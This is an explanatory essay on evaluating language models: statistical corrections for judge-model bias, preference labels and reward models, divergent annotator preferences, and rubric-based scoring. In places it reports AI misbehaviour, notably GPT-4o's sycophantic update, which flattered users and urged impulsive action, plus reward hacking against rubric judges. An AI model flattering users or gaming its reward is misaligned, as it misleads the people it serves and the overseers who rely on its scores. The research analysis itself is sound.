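The researchers tested 21 remedies, all of which used some human labels. The remedies differed in which items people labeled, how the researchers used those labels in the analysis, and how they chose the model. Choosing the model that best matched the human sample, the usual validation procedure, lowered the risk by only about four points compared with always using GPT-4o. Using human labels where they existed and the model's labels elsewhere still produced false differences in at least 30% of cases.

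Statistical corrections produced fewer false differences. One of them, confidence-driven inference, brought their rate down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also caused analyses to miss many more real differences, raising the miss rate by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between the two kinds of error. When a team had only a very small human sample, adding labels from a strong model reduced the overall risk of error.

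Prediction-powered inference is a simpler member of the same family of corrections. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it from methods that survey statisticians had long used. A model labels a large set of items, and both the model and people label a small one. To estimate an average, such as the share of replies that are harmful, the formula is

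estimate = average model label on the large set − average of (model label − human label) on the small set.

The second term measures how far the model's average is off, and subtracting it removes the bias. With *n* items in the small set and *N* in the large one, the 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (model label − human label) / *n* + variance of the model labels / *N*).

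Suppose a judge labels 10,000 replies and calls 30% of them harmful. People and the judge both label another 400, chosen at random. People call 100 of these harmful. The judge agrees on 92, misses 8, and flags 36 that people consider harmless, so it flags 128 in total. It therefore overestimates the harmful share by (128 − 100) / 400, or 7 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for the 10,000 replies is 30% − 7% = 23%.

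| Labels used | Estimated share of harmful replies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's 10,000 | 30% | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| People's 400 | 25% | 20.8% to 29.2% |
| Both, with the correction | 23% | 19.7% to 26.3% |

The interval from the judge's labels alone is the narrowest and the most misleading, because a large number of labels doesn't remove a consistent error. The corrected interval is about as narrow as one from 660 human labels alone, so using the judge saved the team roughly 260 human labels. If the judge and people had disagreed on only four of the 400 replies, the corrected interval would have been about ±1.3 points, which would take about 4,000 human labels without the judge. If they had disagreed on 100, the corrected interval would have been wider than the one from the human labels alone.

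*PPI++* (2023) prevents that last outcome by giving the model's labels a weight, λ, which the method sets according to how useful they are. For an average, this amounts to

estimate = average human label + λ × (average model label on the large set − average model label on the small set).

At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. At λ = 1, it matches the original method, which gives 25% + (30% − 32%) = 23% in the example. The formula lowers the human figure because the judge flagged a slightly larger share of replies in the small set than in the large one, which suggests that the small set happened to contain a higher share of harmful replies than usual.

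*PPI++* claims that its intervals always improve on those from human labels alone. This is hard to reconcile with Baumann and colleagues' finding that 1,000 human labels did better without the model. The results may differ because Baumann and colleagues tested related corrections rather than this one, and counted significant findings instead of measuring intervals.

The basic method requires the small human-labeled set to be a random sample of the same kind of items as the large set. If people label only the replies that users complained about, the correction applies only to those replies. The team also has to choose the judge's prompt before comparing the judge with the labels used for the correction. If it tries 20 prompts and keeps the one that best matches the 400 human labels, the judge will look more accurate on those replies than it is on the rest, so the team needs newly labeled replies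 for the correction.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is riskier than measuring one, because the judge's errors may differ between them. Suppose the judge labels 30% of one chatbot's replies harmful and 27% of another's. If it overstates the first figure by 7 points and the second by 2, the corrected figures are 23% and 25%, and the order reverses. Applying the first chatbot's correction to both would hide the reversal, so each chatbot needs its own human labels.

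Another correction uses the judge's error rates, as Zhou and colleagues did when they estimated the number of faulty questions in BIRD. In the example, the judge detects 92% of harmful replies and falsely flags 36 of 300 harmless ones, or 12%. The estimate is (0.30 − 0.12) / (0.92 − 0.12), or 22.5%, close to the other method's 23%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches and works out when prediction-powered inference is more precise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) presents a bias-corrected estimate that can remain unbiased even when the human-labeled items differ from the rest, if an assumption about the judge's behaviour holds.

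All these methods measure the judge's error against the human labels, so they reproduce any fault in those labels. Suppose that 20 of the 36 replies that only the judge flagged really were harmful, because they contained wrong drug doses that the raters didn't notice. The right estimate of the share of harmful replies is then 28%, only 2 points below the judge's 30%. The correction lowers the figure to 23%, which is 5 points too low, and the confidence interval excludes the right answer.

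Forced-choice labels cause a similar problem even when raters make no mistakes, which is why Guerdan and colleagues question the reliability of prediction-powered inference. If every comment in a dataset divided people as in the earlier example, the method would correct the first judge's figure from 30% to 50%, the share of people who answer "yes" when they have to choose. But 70% accept "yes" as a reasonable answer. If the team needs that figure, more forced-choice labels will only make the 50% estimate more precise.

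## What do preference labels teach when people want different things?

To create a preference label, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The label records which response won, but not why or by how much. Forced yes-or-no ratings have a similar limitation, because they don't show whether the rater would also have accepted the other option. Developers use preference labels anyway because, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains, people are far better at recognising a good response than at defining one.

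The labels train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. Developers then train a chatbot on these rewards, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most reward models connect rewards to choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

probability that people prefer A to B = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))).

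Here *r* is the reward and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% with no gap, 73% with a gap of 1, and 95% with a gap of 3. At a gap of 1, the cross-entropy loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the response with the higher reward and 1.31 if they picked the other.

The formula assumes that each response has one level of quality, the same for everyone, and that anyone who picks the worse response has misjudged it. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap in quality is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether all the annotators found the choice difficult or 60% firmly want A and 40% firmly want B.

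### How a reward model counts votes

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyzed what a reward model learns when people don't share one scale. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to preferences with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model that can give any response any reward.

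For example, a user shares a weak short story and asks for an opinion. Annotators compare a blunt answer (A), a tactful one (B) and a vague one (C). Sixty percent rank them A, B, C. The other 40% dislike bluntness and rank them B, C, A. If annotators compare every pair equally often, each answer wins these shares of its comparisons:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
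| A (blunt) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B (tactful) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C (vague) | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of people prefer A to B. The best-fitting rewards put B 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C, because those gaps make each answer's predicted number of wins match its actual number. With these rewards, the model predicts that only 42% of people prefer A to B. No set of rewards could fit all three pairs. If A were slightly above B on a single scale, and B were far enough above C that everyone preferred B, then A would also be far above C. Nearly everyone would then prefer A to C, but only 60% do.

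Training the chatbot can magnify a small gap in reward between two responses. In Halpern and colleagues' formula for the ideal result of RLHF, training multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(β × reward), where a larger β lets the chatbot move further from its original behaviour. At β = 10, a chatbot that was equally likely to give A and B before training would give B about 21 times as often as A afterwards.

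Borda count may be a reasonable rule here, since B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of people put A last. The usual complaint is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The result also depends on which other answers annotators see, which is harder to defend. If C made up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, A would come first. A language model that happens to produce many paraphrases of the vague answer can therefore determine which of the other two ranks higher, without anyone's preferences changing. Halpern and colleagues also point out that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. This amounts to using the Copeland rule, a different voting rule that counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins. A wins both of its contests, so a step that looks like routine data cleaning changes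 which answer the chatbot learns to give.

Borda count can also reward dishonest rankings. If the 60% pretended to like the tactful answer least and ranked the answers A, C, B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, so their favourite, A, would win. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

None of these rules accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of students are well off and lose one point of benefit from reading about it, while the other 20% gain ten points. Mentioning the grant helps the average student by 1.2 points, but 80% of the labels go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover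 the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. Bradley–Terry does rank responses by average benefit in the special case where hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, therefore argue that developers need some information about the annotators in addition to their choices. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long each person takes to decide, since a quick choice suggests a strong preference. This method requires further assumptions, such as that everyone is equally cautious when deciding.

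### Learning a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of rewards. In one version, the model outputs an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and

probability that people prefer A to B = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A blunt answer that people love or hate can then have a large σ. In the other version, the model assigns a probability to each of several fixed reward levels. This is the counterpart for rewards of the soft labels that some projects use for classification.

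They tested both on data from Anthropic in which annotators had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers didn't tell the reward models which criterion applied to each pair. They checked how often each model gave a higher reward to a harmful answer than to a safe one, using prompts designed to trick chatbots. A standard reward model did so 25% of the time. The version with fixed levels did so 32% of the time when the researchers compared average rewards, but 13% of the time when they compared rewards near the bottom of each distribution (the lowest 1%). On ordinary prompts, it picked the more helpful response 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model.

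The improvement therefore came from using the distribution cautiously. Caution makes sense when one of the hidden standards is safety, but it would also penalise a blunt answer that most people want. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on these rewards, so the experiment shows only which responses the reward models score higher.

Pairwise labels also don't fully determine the distribution of preferences. If half of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50/50. The split is the same if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, even though the natural compromise is B in the first case and A in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that developers need rankings of at least three answers to identify different types of annotator.

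### Why annotators prefer different answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and recorded the likely causes. One disagreement could have several, and these were the most common:

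| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and each could suit some users.

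Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of the disagreements reflect people's differing preferences rather than error. That figure is probably somewhat high. In their scheme, "errors" are faults in the responses that some annotators missed or took less seriously than others did, and there is no category for an annotator who misclicks, as Eva did. Two long answers also nearly always differ in length or layout, so someone looking for a reason for a disagreement can usually find one. The researchers' agreement with each other about the causes was moderate (kappa 0.58 and 0.59).

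They then tested whether reward models recognise pairs of responses that divide people. Ideally, the gap between the two rewards would be small when people disagree and large when they agree. For models that output a single number, the gap identified divided pairs no better than guessing (AUROC 0.40 to 0.49). Training these models on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made them less decisive on pairs where people agreed, but no better at recognising divided pairs. Models that output a distribution reached 0.58 to 0.65 and mostly predicted people's choices about as accurately as the single-number models. The improvement is too small for a developer to rely on such a model to find divisive responses.

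Judge models were just as decisive. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner for 73% of the pairs on which people agreed and 76% of those on which they were most strongly divided. When annotators were split between a response that complied with a sensitive request and one that refused, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. In WildBench, a benchmark that uses a judge model, 21 of the 50 prompts that the researchers' reward model rated most divisive had some responses that complied and others that refused, and the judge always preferred the ones that complied. A developer who deliberately chose a cautious policy would lose points on all 21. To avoid this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend leaving divisive prompts out of general tests of ability.

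### Thumbs-up data in a deployed chatbot

Users also supply preference labels when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

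According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Automated tests before the release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response.

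OpenAI is more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to sycophancy in combination. It believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data likely amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The account doesn't report any retraining of the model without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much difference that data made. OpenAI was less guarded in an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

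Still, the explanation fits what is known about such labels. Someone who shares a weak short story may give praise a thumbs-up, then wish a month later that ChatGPT had pointed out the flaws. The thumbs-up records only the first preference. The A/B test was poorly suited to detect this because it relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices, the same kind of judgement the new reward was based on.

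OpenAI said that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests of sycophancy to its release process, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. For GPT-5, released that August, it also changed the reward. According to the model's documentation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. That replaces reliance on users' approval with a judgement about what counts as sycophantic, which also needs a definition. OpenAI also let users choose between several personalities. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (2025) reports that all of them met the company's internal standard on sycophancy.

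### Collecting preferences from more people

Xu and colleagues argue for preserving variation in labels for its own sake, and they apply this argument to preference data. Most major public preference datasets have either one annotator per item or a single merged label. Xu and colleagues ask developers to choose annotators the way survey researchers choose respondents, starting from the population the model will serve, and to publish each annotator's label.

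Xu and colleagues also want developers to collect ratings and written comments alongside comparisons, because comparisons tend to favour assertive responses. They want annotators to be able to record a tie, too. A forced choice can produce the same 50/50 result when ten people see no difference between two answers as when five strongly prefer each one. In the first case the developer can use either answer, while in the second each answer will displease half of the users. Xu and colleagues concede that collecting all this costs more.

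A diverse group of annotators doesn't help if all the responses they see are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, but if every candidate is secular, the annotators' labels can't show that preference. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and compared the responses these people chose with those of 21 language models. People's choices varied widely within each country. Nearly all the models' English responses leaned towards both secular values and self-expression, but only 41% of people's scores fell in that combination.

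When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Models trained on these more varied sets could learn each of the values tested, while training on the usual sets barely changed them. A judge model both chose the preferred responses and scored the results, so the experiments show what a model can learn from the data but don't measure how satisfied people would be.

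Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the same technique to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons aren't in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt. PRISM, an earlier dataset that also recruited a varied group, had one annotator per prompt.

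Group differences also affect rankings of whole models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two anonymous models at a time and choose between them. Among the 28 models tested, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Participants chose their own topics, so some of the difference may come from what people of different ages ask about rather than what they like in an answer.

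### One policy for everyone

Even if a dataset preserves varied preferences, the developer has to release a model with one policy, a rule for how likely it is to give each response to each prompt. The policy can treat users differently, but someone has to decide when. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three aims developers may have when representing different preferences. A model can present a range of views in one reply, adapt to a perspective that someone specifies, or give different answers in the same proportions as a population would.

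Presenting a range of views suits a contested political question, but it makes replies longer, and length was the most common cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*. Matching the population's proportions is useful for simulating a survey, but in ordinary use the writer with the weak story would get a blunt or tactful answer at random. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains several reward functions whose disagreements match people's, but acknowledges that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population.

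Adapting to the user works well for length, format and tone, which account for much of the disagreement in preference data. It works less well for beliefs. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a model can represent every view across its users and still tell each of them only what they already believe. Adapting to the user can't settle questions of safety either, since someone asking for dangerous instructions would choose the setting that provides them. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should first set a minimum standard that no preference can override, even though this rules out many things people want, and allow for variety above it. Setting that standard still requires someone to choose between the same conflicting views.

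Developers who need a single policy have to decide how to handle conflicting preferences, but that isn't a good reason to discard the individual labels first. Shirali and colleagues show that the best single policy for mixed preferences maximises the average reward across types of user, and developers can't calculate that average from merged labels. They also need the separate labels to find out who loses from the policy they choose.

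OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec shows how a company can make such a decision. OpenAI collected the views of over 1,000 people, adopted some of the changes they suggested, deferred others, and rejected some on grounds of principle or feasibility. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published data from the participants in *CoVal*. The participants, who came from 19 countries, ranked four responses to each prompt, rated criteria for a good response, and could add their own. The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. The shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria, and includes neither of these for this prompt. Hitzig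 and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants, but they released both versions, so anyone can check which views it left out.

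## How does a rubric turn a judgement of quality into a score?

A rubric states what makes a response good, which a preference label does not. Teachers used rubrics long before AI developers did, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) borrows their distinctions between types of rubric. A holistic rubric gives one overall grade. An analytic rubric gives a separate score for each aspect of quality, such as accuracy or style. An atomic rubric breaks quality down into small yes-or-no questions.

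Atomic rubrics suit judge models because each question has only two possible answers. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a judge model graded 100 invented chatbot conversations. It matched the reference answer 87% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion about factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four criteria with graded scales. On those scales it was usually within one step of the reference answer, and a longer scale offers more ways to miss, so the yes-or-no question may not have been easier to judge.

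### From criteria to a number

Some criteria apply to every response in a task, such as "the response is concise", and others apply to only one question. Each criterion has a weight that reflects its importance, and those that describe faults usually have negative weights. The judge marks every criterion as met or unmet, and a formula combines the marks into a score.

Suppose a user asks how to store cooked rice. The rubric gives 5 points for saying how soon to refrigerate it and 3 for explaining how to reheat it, and it has a criterion with weight −2 for unrelated advice. One response gives the time limit but doesn't mention reheating. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out a score that always lies between 0 and 1:

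score = (weights of good points present + weights of faults absent, ignoring the minus sign) / (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs).

If the response includes unrelated advice, it scores 5/10 = 0.5. If it doesn't, it scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

Rao and Callison-Burch's software subtracts points for faults instead and divides by the positive weights alone. The same two responses then score (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375 and 5/8 = 0.625. The software sets any negative total to 0. Both formulas rank the responses to a question in the same order, except when a total is negative. For example, an empty response scores 0.2 under the first formula, because it contains no unrelated advice, while a response with nothing but unrelated advice scores 0. Under the second formula both score 0, so training on these scores would not favour the empty response over the unrelated advice.

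Rao and Callison-Burch let a judge answer "cannot assess" when it can't tell whether a response meets a criterion, but the project must still decide how that answer affects the score. Leaving out the reheating criterion raises the score of the response without unrelated advice from 0.625 to 5/5 = 1, while counting the criterion as unmet keeps the score at 0.625.

### A sum or an overall grade

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions. In one question, a patient has dangerously acidic blood, and the user asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. This is the rubric in shortened form:

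| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the right formula for the total amount needed | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | 4 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results accurately | 3 |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 2 |
| Fails to mention the risks of correcting too fast | −1 |

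Mahmoud and colleagues' formula can give the same score to two responses that a doctor would not consider equally good. Suppose one response recommends 500 mEq, more than three times the right dose, but does everything else well. It loses 5 of the 23 points and scores 0.78. A response that gives the right dose but leaves out the calculation steps and the remark about the base deficit also loses 5 points, so it gets the same score.

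The alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one grade from 1 to 10. The judge can then give a low grade to a response that is good except for a dangerous dose. But nobody can check how the judge weighed the criteria, as they could with a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with the overall grade. They found fixed weights easier to interpret but "brittle", and left the choice to developers.

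GPT-4o or o3-mini wrote a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions, using a reference answer to list an average of 7.5 criteria. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and compared several ways of producing the reward, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the simplest, the judge graded each response from 1 to 10 with no guidance. In others, it used the reference answer, a fixed list of generic criteria, or the rubric for that question. With the rubric, the researchers either added up its scores for the criteria or had it give one overall grade.

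Using a rubric to give an overall grade raised the trained model's score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, compared with unguided grading. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points. The generic list did worse than rubrics written for individual questions because it missed what each question required. Grading with a rubric had a small but consistent advantage over using a judge with the reference answer.

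The GPQA result is more convincing evidence that the model improved than the HealthBench result, because GPQA's multiple-choice questions have fixed answers. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the final answers, so some of the gain there may come from the model learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts.

Checking a response against a fixed answer is using a rubric with one criterion, "the final answer matches the key". If that criterion has a weight of 1, the formula gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is the usual reward for training on mathematics and code, though for code the criterion may be that a program passes its tests. A longer rubric extends the same method to questions on which a response can be partly right.

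Changing the details of the rubrics had a modest effect in a further test on HealthBench. Models trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2%. Removing the criteria for faults left the score unchanged, and removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised it slightly, to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are bad at anticipating the faults that matter most. Inconsistent wording may also have contributed. In their training runs, they gave each criterion for a fault a positive weight, assuming it would describe avoiding the fault. But the last criterion in the bicarbonate rubric describes committing the fault. If the judge applied that criterion literally and added up the weights, it would reward a response for leaving out the warning.

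### Who should write the criteria?

Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested them on 1,000 others. In each case the judge gave one overall grade.

| What the judge had besides the question and response | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
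| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' when the model had a good answer to work from, and worse when it didn't. But some reference answers contain little to work from. For one chemistry question, the reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven criteria, and under its published weights that answer would score only 0.24. It was reasonable to require more, since the question called for an explanation, but the model had to supply the additional criteria itself. One of them gives 4 points for explaining how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The model copied that word, apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", from the question instead of rewarding a response that questioned it.

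In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters who writes the rubric when a judge chooses between two responses. They selected 1,147 pairs from existing preference datasets, favouring pairs with complex instructions, faulty reasoning, or a worse response that was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only the criteria both supported. Most rubrics had four to six criteria. The table shows how often four of the seven judges picked the response people had preferred.

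| Judge | No rubric | The judge's own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges did better with human-written rubrics than with their own, by 22 to 28 percentage points. More computing didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini did no better with 32 sampled rubrics than with four. Gemini 3 Flash, however, reached 75% with only two human criteria chosen at random.

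Five methods of generating rubrics using a model recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and over half of the criteria each method produced matched no human criterion. Some of the unmatched criteria may still have been sensible, but others reversed the verdict. In one case, a user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge rejected a response that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%.

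The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues looked for cases that mislead judges. The models also had no reference answers, and having them helped considerably in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. The two studies suggest that a model can write criteria but needs guidance from a person or a good answer on what matters.

For some subjects, only certain people have the knowledge a rubric needs. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, worked with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with residents of two Indian states to define what makes a picture appropriate for objects they know well. One object was the guide cane, which its user holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles. GPT-4o's rubric for the cane required a red band near the bottom. The participants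 explained that red tape often signals that the user is both deaf and blind, so a picture of an ordinary guide cane shouldn't need a red band. For a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing by touch, GPT-4o's rubric required a screen.

### Criteria that change with use

People often work out what they care about by judging examples, so in their workshops Johnson and colleagues first showed participants pictures of an object and asked whether each picture could represent it to the public, and why. They then asked for a list of the most important criteria. Zhang and colleagues' annotators, in contrast, never saw the responses, so they could not write criteria to favour one.

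Someone who writes a rubric before seeing any responses may not foresee an unusual fault, while someone who writes it afterwards may produce criteria that fit those responses and few others. The labels from Johnson and colleagues' rubrics matched the participants' majority view on over 80% of the workshop pictures, but the researchers acknowledge that they wrote the criteria using those same judgements. A fairer test would use new pictures and new judgements.

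Citing earlier work in political science, they also note that a definition often needs revision once someone tries to apply it. A project that changes a criterion halfway through has to regrade the earlier responses, just as it would have to relabel earlier items after changing an annotation schema.

Two researchers interpreted a simple criterion in their guide cane rubric differently. It said that the body of the cane "must have sections that are a white color". The researcher who wrote it meant that any white section would do, but a researcher who hadn't attended the workshops took the plural to mean at least two white sections. They agreed on this criterion for 88% of 50 pictures. Changing the wording to "at least one section" would remove the ambiguity.

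That wording is ambiguous, while another criterion is vague. It prohibits "heavy" embellishment on a Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, and the two graders agreed on it only 58% of the time. One grader had run the workshops and remembered that participants accepted a patterned border but not extra decoration on the body of the saree. The other had only the written criterion and allowed no embellishment at all. To fix this, the project would have to write down what the participants had said or show graders borderline examples.

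Johnson and colleagues counted a picture as appropriate only if it met every criterion, so a disagreement over one criterion could change the final label. The two graders gave the same final label to just 64% of the pictures for the guide cane. A weighted sum would have reduced the effect of each disagreement, but a picture of a cane with a crooked handle could then have scored well by meeting the other criteria.

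The rubrics also left out criteria that participants strongly disagreed on, such as whether a cane with red tape was acceptable. Omitting them makes a rubric easier to apply, but Johnson and colleagues warn that it may reproduce the dominant view.

### How accurately judges apply a criterion

As with rare labels, raw agreement can be misleading when most responses meet a criterion. One guide-cane criterion ruled out deformed canes. Nine of the 50 canes were deformed, and GPT-4o caught only about one of them, yet it agreed with the human grader on 84% of pictures. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on met and unmet cases, was (100% + 11%)/2, or about 56%. Guessing would give 50%.

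*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 single criteria for whether a response followed its instructions. To build the test set, four judge models first marked whole lists of criteria, and the researchers discarded every criterion all four agreed on. The judges then marked the remaining criteria one at a time, and the ones they now agreed on became the easy set. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the arguments, and the cases these two agreed on became the hard set.

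On the hard set, balanced accuracy ranged from 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o to 83% for Gemini 3 Pro and 85% for o3. The score for o3 isn't independent of the labels, which o3 helped to set. The labels are also imperfect, matching people's verdicts on 85% of a sample of 160 criteria from both sets. Pan and colleagues chose the hard set's criteria because judges disagreed about them, so accuracy on a typical rubric should be higher.

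Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, studied more typical criteria but applied them to much longer material. They had people label 2,458 cases, each based on either a research report or the full record of an AI agent's work on a coding task. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the reports, and GPT-5.4 had 89.4% on the coding records. The human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges did about as well as people. But the researchers had first removed criteria that were ambiguous, subjective or impossible to check from the output. The results therefore measure how well judges apply clear criteria, not how they would handle a criterion like "heavy" embellishment. Many real rubrics are less clear, and even physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of HealthBench cases.

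Judges most often made mistakes by accepting partial evidence or adding their own requirements. In one coding record, a hidden instruction told the agent never to reveal secret keys or mention the rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused but cited the rule. The criterion required the agent not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions, but the judge marked it as met because the agent had kept the key secret.

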